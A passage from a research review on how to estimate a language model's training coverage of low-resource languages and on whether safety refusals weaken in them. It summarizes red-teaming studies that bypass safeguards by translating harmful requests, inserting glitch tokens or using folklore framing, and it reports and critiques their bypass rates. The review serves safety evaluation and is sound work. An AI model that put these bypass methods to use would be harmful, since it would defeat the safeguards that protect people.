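Miyashita flags every token whose score is more than two standard deviations below the average. This flags 4.88% of the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120B, 3.87% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.17% in Gemma-2-2B. These percentages are hard to interpret because a normal distribution would put about 2.3% of tokens below that cutoff however well the model was trained. The lowest-scoring Gemma tokens are mostly control characters and single letters that look like redundant entries. Miyashita does not check the flagged tokens against a labeled set of faulty tokens.

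### From under-trained tokens to glitch tokens

Many researchers instead define a "glitch token" by a model's behavior, as any token that makes the model respond in a way that does not fit its input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and labeled it a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 tokens. Glitch tokens tended to cluster in embedding space, so the researchers built a detector based on this clustering. At best, 99.44% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens (precision), but on average it found only 63.20% of all glitch tokens (recall).

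Later detectors rely less on the embeddings. *GlitchProber* (2024) examines activity in the model's middle layers, starting from a small labeled sample. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searches for tokens that make the model's next-token predictions as uncertain as possible, so it can find glitch tokens whose embeddings look normal.

Defining glitch tokens by a model's behavior produces much higher counts. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested ten models on the repeat, spell and count tasks and labeled 12% to 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1%. They found 6,240 in one version of Mistral 7B, while Land and Bartolo's test found 53 in a later version. A glitch token is not necessarily under-trained, because the models failed only the counting task on 15% to 29% of these tokens, and counting letters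 is difficult for language models even in familiar words.

*GlitchPatch* also repairs glitch tokens, and its success is evidence about coverage. Without changing the model, it searches for other tokens that spell the same characters and replaces each glitch token in the input with the combination the model handles best. This fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 71% for the best of three rival methods, all of which need access to the model's internals. In one example, a model described "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a fort-building game, but answered correctly when a space split the name into two familiar words.

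Tang and colleagues also asked five models about things whose names contain glitch tokens. The share of relevant answers rose from 43.7% to 69.3% after the repair. The models must already have learned something about many of these subjects and failed only because of how the tokenizer split the names. An under-trained token is therefore good evidence that the token was rare in the training data, but weak evidence that the data lacked text on the subject.

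### Do under-trained tokens weaken refusals?

Land and Bartolo suggest that under-trained tokens could help people get around a model's safeguards by giving the model input unlike its training data. They did not test this, and no published study appears to relate how often a token occurred in training to a model's refusal rate.

The closest evidence comes from studies of glitch tokens. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tokens can readily bypass safety mechanisms, and that editing their embeddings cut the average rate of unsafe outputs from 96.36% to 2.87%. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, which gave unsafe outputs to 23.4% of the requests on average. Their repair, which split the same text into different tokens, lowered the rate to 6.1%.

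That drop is good evidence that the way a model reads a string can affect whether it refuses. The difference between 96% and 23% also suggests that the danger depends heavily on which tokens testers choose and how they use them. But the second experiment gives no rate for the same requests without glitch tokens, or with normal tokens in their place. It also doesn't show whether splitting a normal token into unusual pieces would change refusals.

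The comparison between repair methods is a further reason for caution, because it suggests that refusals depend on more than whether the model can read the token. GlitchCleaner repaired more tokens than GlitchEdit on all three models. Yet unsafe outputs stayed at 15.6% with GlitchCleaner and fell to 8.8% with GlitchEdit, which targets unsafe behavior directly. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that even a very common character can disrupt refusals, though that character is rare as a token on its own.

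Researchers could test the indicator directly with a model such as OLMo. They could choose tokens that appeared ten, a thousand or a million times in pretraining, match them for length and type, add them to the same harmful and harmless requests, and compare the refusal rates. If refusals of harmful requests weakened steadily as the tokens became rarer, the indicator would be a useful warning sign. If they weakened only for tokens that never appeared in pretraining, it would be of little use for predicting failures in whole languages or subjects.

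Even then, such tokens would account for few failures in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens in only 1.9% of the questions on four standard benchmarks, although the share was 7.6% for programming problems.

These indicators also reflect pretraining much more than safety training. Miyashita compared the output embeddings of Gemma-2-2B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The groups of tokens along the 30 strongest directions were the same, and the scores for how tightly they clustered differed by less than 0.003. Someone with only those embeddings would be very unlikely to learn which languages the safety training covered. The embeddings of Qwen2.5-1.5B changed more, but the main change was that words in several languages replaced groups of punctuation marks.

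### What the order of merges reveals

Single tokens are a poor guide to whole languages, but *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the proportions of languages in a tokenizer's training text from the order of its merges. Each merge joins the pair of tokens that was most frequent at that point, so an outsider who knows how frequent the pairs are in each language can work out which mixtures would have produced that order.

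In this example, a tokenizer is trained only on English and Spanish, and English makes up an unknown share a of the training data. The counts below are invented, for samples of equal size.

| Pair | Count in English | Count in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 2 |
| d + e | 6 | 26 |
| i + n | 20 | 5 |

Suppose the first merge is "th". It must have been at least as frequent as "de" in the mixture:

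30a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 6a + 26(1 − a), so a ≥ 0.5

Suppose the second merge is "de". It must have been at least as frequent as "in", whose count the first merge did not change:

6a + 26(1 − a) ≥ 20a + 5(1 − a), so a ≤ 0.6

Two merges are enough to place the English share between 50% and 60%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each gives an inequality for every pair that was less frequent at that step. Because an outsider's samples never match the original text exactly, some of these inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore use linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, to find the proportions that minimize the total violation.

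They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With 112 languages, the average base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error was −7.69, or a typical error of about 0.014 percentage points per language. The error was about 1.2 points for random guessing and about 0.6 points for a simpler method that assigns each token in the vocabulary to the language where it is most common.

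Those tests drew their samples from the same collection of web text as the tokenizer's training data, an advantage that an outsider studying a commercial tokenizer lacks. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia to analyze tokenizers trained on web text in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. That is still far better than guessing, but it is larger than almost any low-resource language's share of the training data. The method can reliably distinguish a tokenizer trained on a great deal of Spanish from one trained on almost none, but it may not be able to distinguish 0.01% Igbo from 0.1%.

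The estimated share of non-English training text varies widely among commercial tokenizers. It was only 3.2% for the GPT-3.5 tokenizer, which GPT-4 also used, and most of the remaining text was computer code. For the GPT-4o tokenizer it was 39%, and 68 languages each made up at least 0.1% of the text. The first Llama tokenizer, which Llama 2 reused, was trained on text that was an estimated 0.0% Chinese, Arabic or Hindi.

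However, a tokenizer's training text can differ from the model's, and this difference produces under-trained tokens. Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 23.1% of the text for the Llama tokenizer, whereas Meta reported 4.5% for the model. Non-English text made up a tiny share of the training text for GPT-4's tokenizer, but the model nearly always gave relevant answers in Chinese and Russian when Shen and colleagues tested it. A language's share of the tokenizer's text is therefore best read as a sign of the developer's priorities when building the tokenizer, and those priorities can change before or during pretraining.

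### Why rare scripts can escape detection

A search for under-trained tokens can miss a language that was absent from the tokenizer's training text. Such a language has few or no tokens of its own, so the search may have nothing to flag.

Many tokenizers fall back on bytes to represent text in a language with thin coverage. UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, uses one byte for each character in the basic English set, which includes digits and common punctuation, and two to four bytes for every other character. The first letter of the Ethiopic script, used for Amharic, consists of the bytes E1, 88 and 80 in hexadecimal. A tokenizer without a token for this letter can represent it with three tokens, one for each byte.

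Each of those byte tokens may be well trained, because other scripts use the same bytes. E1 also begins Georgian and Khmer letters. The second and later bytes of a character can take only 64 values, which all scripts share, so any character without its own token helps train the tokens for those bytes. Each of the three bytes could appear millions of times in the training data while the Ethiopic letter hardly ever appears. The embeddings of the byte tokens would look normal, because it is the sequence that has thin coverage, and no single token represents the sequence.

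Land and Bartolo's procedure is also not designed for this case, because it excludes tokens that hold only part of a character. It is hard to prompt a model to repeat a fragment that is not valid text. Their indicators can still pick out single-byte tokens that never appeared in training, but an unused byte token may have nothing to do with a rare language. One of the 13 bytes with short embeddings in gpt-oss is C4, which begins the Polish letters "ą" and "ę". It probably never appeared as its own token in training because the tokenizer has tokens for the common characters that contain it.

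A rare script shows up among under-trained tokens when the vocabulary contains one of its characters. Mistral's tokenizer has a token for a character from Limbu, a script of the eastern Himalayas, and Land and Bartolo consistently found it among the most under-trained. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Miyashita's lowest-scoring tokens include the Thai words for "that" and "have" and fragments of Arabic and Hebrew. These scores at least point towards particular scripts, but Miyashita did not test how well the model reads them.

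A list of under-trained tokens can be misleading about which languages a model covers poorly. In the 7B version of Llama 2, the 20 confirmed under-trained tokens relate mostly to long non-English words, such as the Dutch "Mediabestanden" ("media files"). Llama 2 reused the tokenizer of the first Llama model, whose Wikipedia data included Dutch among its 20 languages. Chinese, Arabic and Hindi made up no measurable share of that tokenizer's training text. Someone who ranked languages by their number of under-trained tokens could therefore conclude that Dutch had worse coverage than Hindi. Checking the tokenizer's merge list, or counting how many tokens each language needs per word, would correct that mistake.

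## Signs of thin coverage outside the model

Most researchers who compare a model's safety across languages infer training coverage without examining the model's weights. They use a language's share of the web, its average number of tokens per word, counts of phrases in published training data, or the probability the model assigns to a text.

### A language's share of the web

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, because developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their pretraining data. With the usual cut-offs of 1% and 0.1%, Polish and Dutch are high-resource, Hebrew and Hindi medium-resource, and Yoruba and Khmer low-resource. These cut-offs are conventions, and there is no known reason for models to behave differently on either side of one. Indonesian (1.10%),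 for example, falls just above the upper cut-off and Korean (0.84%) just below it.

A language's share of Common Crawl predicts how well models handle it. Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and a panel of three AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. A language's average score had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of its share, and 0.84 without the Indo-European languages. German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. German has about 60,000 times Fijian's share of pages, so between these two languages the score falls by about 0.12 for every tenfold drop in share.

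At that rate, Maltese, with 0.003% of pages, would score about 0.47, but it scored around 0.74. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from curated translations and long-term institutional support as an official language of the European Union.

The shares of small languages are also uncertain because CLD2, the program that labels each page's language, makes many mistakes. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight language detectors on lines of web text in 109 languages, labeled by volunteers who were mostly native speakers. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the text in a language and rarely applies that label to other text. CLD2 averaged 79.3 out of 100 on the 68 languages it covers, but 49.5 on all 109, because it scores zero on any language it does not cover.

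Even rare language-detection errors can distort a language's measured share of a crawl when that share is small. If a detector mislabeled one English page in 10,000 as Kinyarwanda, those pages would make up 0.004% of the crawl, more than the 0.003% that Common Crawl reports for Kinyarwanda.

A language's share of the web is the most misleading guide to a model's training data when the developer adds its own data. Chinese makes up about 5% of Common Crawl's pages, but Alibaba, a Chinese company, probably trains its Qwen models on a larger proportion of Chinese text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* suggests that Qwen3's training data likely differs from the web in this way. Chinese is also the exception to the pattern the paper reports in the model's internal activations. The researchers could not check how much of Qwen3's training data is Chinese because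 they had no breakdown by language.

### Tokens per word

A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it uses per word:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

The Nepali sentence "ma nepālī bolchhu" means "I speak Nepali", and both versions have three words. If a tokenizer has single tokens for "I" and "speak" but splits "Nepali" into "Nepal" and "i", the English sentence takes four tokens, a fertility of 4/3, or 1.33. In Devanagari, the script used for Nepali, the three words have one, six and six characters, counting vowel signs separately. GPT-2's tokenizer splits all these characters apart, so the Nepali sentence takes at least 13 tokens, a fertility of at least 13/3, or 4.33.

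High fertility, meaning many tokens per word, suggests that the tokenizer's training text contained little of the language, because byte-pair encoding builds long tokens only from strings that occur often in that text. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured fertility on translations of the same text. Ukrainian averaged 2.66 tokens per word across six tokenizers, compared with 2.25 for Polish and 2.28 for Czech. These languages have similarly complex grammar, so Ovcharov attributes the difference partly to a shortage of Ukrainian training text. Fertility also varies between tokenizers, which makes it more specific to a model than a language's share of web text. Greek took 2.29 tokens per word with Llama 4 Maverick's tokenizer and 5.73 with Qwen3's.

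Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested whether fertility predicts accuracy. They gave models multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages on five subjects, including elementary mathematics, microeconomics and international law. For each of ten models and each subject, they fitted a straight line:

accuracy = a + b × fertility

All 50 values of b were negative, so accuracy tended to be lower in languages with higher fertility. The steepest line was for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, with a = 0.953 and b = −0.185. It predicts 58% accuracy in a language with two tokens per word and 40% in one with three.

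The lines fit the results much better in some cases than in others. R², the proportion of the variation in accuracy that a line accounts for, ranged from 0.000, for DeepSeek R1 on global facts, to 0.523, for Aya 23 35B on elementary mathematics, and was below 0.10 in 14 of the 50 cases. Only 12 of the slopes remained statistically significant after Lundin and colleagues corrected for running 50 tests. None of the slopes for DeepSeek R1 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the more accurate models, was significant even before the correction.

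The highest R² comes from Aya's scores on the mathematics questions, which averaged 25.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the line mostly describes variation around chance. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that languages with high fertility tend to have less training data, and their study cannot separate the two effects. They also did not test refusals.

Experiments that vary only the tokenizer have produced conflicting results. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites three sets of them. In the first, fertility (the average number of tokens per word) did not reliably predict performance. In the second, models did better when their tokenizers compressed text into fewer tokens, especially smaller models. In the third, a tokenizer designed to use as few tokens as possible did not produce better models.

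Fertility is also a poor guide when the tokenizer and the model learned from different text. *LAMB* (2026) compares 12 tokenizers used in models that process Latin and finds a correlation of −0.94 between fertility and part-of-speech tagging accuracy. But the LAMB model, whose pretraining corpus differed from its tokenizer's, had the highest fertility of the Latin-specific models and still outscored the others.

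High fertility sometimes has little to do with a shortage of text. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, describe building an English–Nepali tokenizer that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. Twice they added more Nepali text, and the number did not change. The cause was a rule, inherited from GPT-2, that splits text into words before byte-pair encoding begins. It defines a word as an unbroken run of letters, but Unicode classes Nepali vowel signs as marks rather than letters. The rule therefore cut every word at its vowel signs, and byte-pair encoding cannot merge across those cuts.

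Regmi and colleagues then trained two tokenizers on identical text, changing only the rule. The original rule gave 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the corrected one gave 1.58. When they raised the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95%, fertility changed by 1.7% under the original rule and by 33.9% under the corrected one. Their measurements of released tokenizers show both causes of high fertility:

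| Tokenizer | Cuts words at vowel signs | Tokens per English word | Tokens per Nepali word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | 1.28 | 10.97 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Yes | 1.24 | 6.98 |
| Qwen2.5 | Yes | 1.26 | 6.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 1.23 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3 | Yes | 1.24 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4o | No | 1.23 | 2.32 |

DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer keeps vowel signs attached, so Regmi and colleagues attribute its high fertility to a lack of Devanagari text. An outsider can check whether high fertility comes from the word-splitting rule or from a lack of text by running the rule alone and counting the pieces. This count is the lowest fertility that any amount of training text could achieve. For Nepali, GPT-2's rule gives a minimum of 4.67 pieces per word. Of the popular text-generation models that Regmi and colleagues classified on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 63% use a rule that keeps only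 letters together and so detaches vowel signs.

Grammar affects fertility too. The single Finnish word "talossani" means "in my house", and Finnish averaged 2.99 tokens per word in Ovcharov's measurements, twice as many as Spanish. Thai and Chinese are written without spaces between words, so their fertility depends on how the researcher divides the text.

### Counting phrases in open training data

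Some developers publish the text they used for pretraining, which allows outsiders to count what it contains. Dolma, an open corpus created for the OLMo models, has about three trillion tokens. Reading through all of it for every query would be far too slow, so search tools such as infini-gram use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the six words "to be or not to be", the array looks like this:

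| Row | Starts at word | Text from that word to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

Every occurrence of a phrase begins one of these rows, and alphabetical order puts those rows next to each other. To count "to be", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it. These are rows 5 and 6, so the phrase occurs twice. The program finds each end of the block by checking the middle row, discarding the half that cannot contain that end, and repeating. In a corpus of three trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps for each end.

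The result is an exact count of a string, but a fact can be worded in many ways. A search for "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" misses "Rwanda's capital, Kigali" and any statement of the fact in Kinyarwanda. Researchers who use corpus counts to predict hallucinations therefore often count passages that mention both "Kigali" and "Rwanda". This finds more statements of the fact, but it also includes passages that don't state it, such as hotel addresses.

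Ideas are even harder to count. Training data might include thousands of accounts of relatives pressuring an elderly person to change a will, spread across novels, court reports and advice columns that share no common phrase. A low count for any one phrase would therefore be weak evidence that the data covers the subject thinly. A high count can also mislead, because a corpus may contain hundreds of copies of the same page.

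Most companies do not publish their pretraining data, so counts from Dolma or another open corpus are only a proxy for what their models were trained on. Like web share, these counts do not reflect text the company may have added or removed.

### The model's own probabilities

A model that has trained on a great deal of similar text should predict a new passage well. Perplexity measures how well it does so. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on:

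perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average per-token penalty that pretraining reduces. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if four tokens were equally likely at each step. High perplexity on ordinary prose in a language suggests thin pretraining coverage of that language.

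Comparisons between models are difficult because perplexity depends on the tokenizer. The model in this example gave the whole text a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64. Suppose another model gives the same text the same probability but splits it into six tokens. Its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the text no better. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, avoids this problem by measuring bits per byte:

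bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the whole text) / number of bytes

Both models need 6 bits for the text, so if it is 12 bytes long, both score 0.5 bits per byte. This score works for comparing models on the same text but is less reliable for comparing languages. A Devanagari character takes three bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one, so a Nepali translation may have more bytes than the English original and score lower for that reason alone. A fairer comparison uses the total number of bits the model needs for each translation of the same passage.

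The tokenizer can also change the probabilities. Meister cites an experiment in which giving a string its own token made a model assign it up to 17 times the probability it had as two tokens. Some text is easy to predict whatever the model has read, so a repetitive legal notice can have a lower perplexity than an original poem, even in a language with plenty of training text. Outsiders often cannot calculate perplexity for closed models, because many companies do not reveal the probabilities a model assigns to text a user supplies.

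Researchers also use these probabilities to test whether a text was in a model's training data, which is known as membership inference. The simplest test flags a text if its perplexity is unusually low. A common refinement scores only the text's least likely tokens, because a text from the training data should contain few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

Membership inference tests often fail. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several on models whose training data is public, and in most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. Such models usually train on each text only about once, which leaves little trace. Many texts outside the training data also share long passages with texts inside it, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

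Tests that seemed to detect whether a model had trained on a text were often detecting something else, such as the text's date. Researchers might compare articles written before a model's training with articles written afterwards, and a test can separate the two groups just because the newer articles mention newer events. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that on several standard datasets, simple methods that never used the model outperformed the published tests.

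Even a reliable membership test would be of limited use for measuring coverage. It could show that a model had trained on one Wolof news story, but the model might have trained on very little other Wolof. Average perplexity over a varied sample of new Wolof text would be more informative.

### What developers disclose about safety data

The largest gap in this evidence concerns safety training. For example, low perplexity in Thai does not show whether the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests in Thai.

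Developers publish much less about this stage. They list forbidden subjects in their usage policies, and their safety reports often include test results for categories such as self-harm or weapons. But developers usually do not disclose how many training examples each category had, or in which languages. A model might score well on English-language weapons tests after training on 50,000 examples or 500, and the published result would not show which.

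Lists of supported languages are sometimes more informative. Meta officially supports eight languages for Llama 3.3: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. It warns that output in other languages may not meet its standards for safety and helpfulness. The list does not follow web share, since it includes Thai, with 0.37% of Common Crawl's pages, but not Japanese, with 5.72%. However, it does not show how much safety data Meta used for each language.

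A few developers release their training data. The Allen Institute for AI published the post-training data for its Tülu 3 models, including the safety examples, so anyone can count the languages and subjects. Its main safety datasets are in English. For most leading models, outsiders have to rely on informed judgment, as Burkert and colleagues did when they put Korean and Arabic in a higher tier than their web shares suggest. Such judgment may be a better guide to safety coverage than web share, but the developers of those models have not published the figures needed to check it.

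## Refusals in languages with little training data

Most evidence about refusals outside English comes from tests in which models receive the same harmful requests in many languages. Yong and colleagues found GPT-4's Scots Gaelic failure in 2023 through such a test. They translated every AdvBench request into twelve languages and GPT-4's answers back into English. Human annotators then judged whether each answer engaged with the request, refused it or did neither.

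The paper's best-known figure is a success rate of 79% in low-resource languages, against under 1% in English, but the 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any one of four languages. It describes an attacker who keeps trying. The rates for single languages were much lower:

| Language | Resource level in the paper | Harmful answers | Refusals | Unclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
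| English | High | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Hindi | High | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | Medium | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Zulu | Low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | Low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

Across the four low-resource languages, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer 35% of the time on average. It refused least often in Hmong, yet it gave harmful answers there only about half as often as in Zulu, because two thirds of its Hmong answers were unclear. Some of the unclear answers repeated a phrase or made no sense. Others explained a sensitive word instead of following the instruction, or named the language and translated the request into English. In one case, GPT-4 was asked for a hacking script and took "script" to mean a theater script. Yong and colleagues did not establish whether Google's translations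 or GPT-4's weak grasp of the languages caused these answers.

Some of the harmful answers may have been of little use to an attacker, because the annotators counted any answer that engaged with the request on topic as harmful, whether or not its instructions would work. Yong and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 gave more detailed answers, with more technical vocabulary, to a role-play prompt in English.

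Poor translation is less of a concern in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, also from 2023, because Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate its 315 harmful requests into nine languages and a second group of native speakers check a sample. Later studies still use the resulting test set, MultiJail. Google Translate translated the answers into English, and GPT-4 then judged them, with a separate label for irrelevant or incoherent ones. The table gives the share of all answers that were unsafe, averaged over three languages at each resource level.

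| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Unsafe answers were about three times as common in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. But much of ChatGPT's low-resource rate comes from Bengali, in which it gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of requests. Its average for the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, was about 8.3%. Bengali now has enough web text to count as medium-resource. Reclassifying it would raise ChatGPT's medium-resource average to 15.6% and lower its low-resource average to 8.3%, reversing their order. GPT-4 would still have a higher average in low-resource languages (8.9%) than in medium-resource ones (6.3%).

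Language mattered less when Deng and colleagues combined the requests with an English prompt designed to defeat safeguards. ChatGPT then gave unsafe responses to 72% of the requests in English and an average of 81% in the other languages, with no clear trend by resource level. For GPT-4, the rates were 28% in English and an average of 41% in the other languages. Deng and colleagues suggest that the malicious prompt affects the model's decision much more than the language does.

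### Ten models in 79 languages

A much larger test appeared in October 2026. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, evaluated ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The study measures how often translation turns a safe answer into an unsafe one:

bypass rate = requests answered safely in English but unsafely in translation / requests answered safely in English

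Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 harmful requests safely in English, and 24 of those 80 get an unsafe answer in Hausa. The bypass rate is 24/80, or 30%. It excludes the 20 requests that already got unsafe answers in English. If ten of those 20 got safe answers in Hausa, the model's overall unsafe rate would rise from 20% to 34%. Comparing these totals would show a net increase of only 14 unsafe answers, even though 24 requests went from a safe answer to an unsafe one.

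The models' mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, but some of these bypasses would occur without a change of language. A model that answers a borderline request unsafely one time in ten will sometimes answer it safely in English and then unsafely when asked again in English, and an automated grader can misjudge either answer. Repeating the English requests would show how much of the bypass rate is due to chance.

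Welo Data (2026), a division of Welocalize, announced the research in a press release in which it calls itself a leader in multilingual AI training data. The company therefore stands to gain if developers decide they need more such data. It also advises businesses to demand multilingual audits before they deploy a model.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) is an earlier account of what appears to be the same evaluation. The team drew its requests from AdvBench, MultiJail and other public sets, covering 14 categories of harm. It translated them with commercial machine translation, had people check samples, and graded the answers automatically. The ten models produced more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 per model in each language.

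The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages, such as Zulu and Yoruba, and in the Nilo-Saharan languages of central and eastern Africa than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If a model gave unsafe answers to 25% of requests in the Indo-European group, it would give them to roughly 35% to 39% in the two African families. Word order, the only grammatical feature Welo Data tested, made no meaningful difference. The company suggests that the differences between families follow the amount of data available in each.

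Bad translation is another possible explanation. Migone reports that the ranking of language families that the models share is confounded with "translation degeneracy", so the families with the most failures may also be the ones that translation software handles worst. The differences between models survived every control. This is a problem for predicting failures from web text, because a language's share of the web is the same for every model and so can predict only the pattern the models share, which bad translation might explain.

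*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Severe mistranslations account for the outliers in its results.

Bypass rates are also unreliable for comparing models. Migone calculated them under three conditioning schemes that estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though their answers stayed the same. In an invented example, model A safely answers 90 requests about violence and 10 about fraud in English, and translation makes 18 of the violence answers and 6 of the fraud answers unsafe. Model B safely answers 50 of each, and translation makes 15 of the violence answers and 20 of the fraud answers unsafe. Model A has the lower bypass rate when all requests are pooled (24% against 35%), but model B has the lower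 rate when the violence and fraud rates are averaged (35% against 40%).

The size of a model's gap between languages can also mislead, because a model that complied with every request in every language would have no gap. According to Welo Data, the models whose unsafe rates rose most outside English, by 20 to 25 points, had strong safeguards in English, while models whose rates barely changed gave many unsafe answers in every language. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, likewise reports that stronger performance in English often comes with a larger gap.

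### Smaller tests of newer models

Faruna wrote requests directly in four Nigerian languages instead of using machine translation. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. According to Faruna, Yoruba has the largest online presence of the four languages and Igala, with about two million speakers, has the smallest. The results for these two languages are consistent with the idea that models refuse less often in languages with less training data.

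The test used only 14 requests in each language, and the difference between Yoruba and Igala was about three requests. The English requests were blunt, whereas the others presented the same harmful purpose as folklore, history or advice to a traditional ruler. Such framing can get past safeguards in English too, so the test cannot separate the effect of language from that of framing. Repeating it with similarly framed English requests could separate the two.

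Faruna's summary measure, the share of English refusals lost in another language, also differs between the paper's formula and its table. The formula is 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate in that language to the rate in English, which for Igala is 1 − 0.35/0.90, or 0.61. The table lists 0.55, which is 0.90 − 0.35.

A small test of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad drew 100 requests from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, and machine-translated them into five languages. Gaikwad left the 25 requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, out of the results. The model reproduced English lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so including these requests would have made it look safer in Yoruba when it was only less capable.

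A small moderation model labeled the answers to the other 75 requests. Fifty were plain requests and 25 came with a passage of context.

| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 plain requests | Unsafe answers to 25 requests with context | Overall unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 10.7% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 9.3% |
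| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 6.7% |

The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in the other languages. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Gaikwad's statistical test treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests. But even for Tagalog alone, the difference of five unsafe answers to none in English would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the true rates were equal.

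However, the size of the gap does not follow the amount of web text in each language. Hindi, a medium-resource language, had the same overall rate as Yoruba, and Tagalog, with about 0.01% of web pages, had the lowest rate outside English. The samples are too small to rule out a modest trend, but the results for this model fit a divide between English and all other languages at least as well as a steady decline with decreasing web text.

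Gaikwad compares the 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and takes the difference as a sign that safety training has improved. The comparison exaggerates the change because the 2023 test allowed four attempts in different languages. That test also used a different model and a different set of requests.

Gaikwad also thinks the rates are a lower bound, because requests adapted to local culture might succeed more often than literal translations. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tests open models in up to 60 languages, gives mixed support for this. It compares four leading models in eight languages. Local adaptation made attacks on Apertus, a small model, more successful in all eight, but made attacks on the other three models less successful in most of them.

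The same paper shows that the effect of translation depends heavily on the model. Translation raised the success rate of HarmBench requests from 0% to 13.7% for Olmo, whereas Llama was most vulnerable in English. Some answers repeated endlessly, which distorted the rates in certain languages.

### When the model or the judge cannot read the language

A model may give few harmful answers only because it did not understand the requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) therefore measures comprehension alongside safety in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Of the six models tested, Aya 101 could appear safe because it understood so little. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini understood enough to answer harmfully, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly less likely to give a harmful answer in Yoruba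 or Pidgin than in English.

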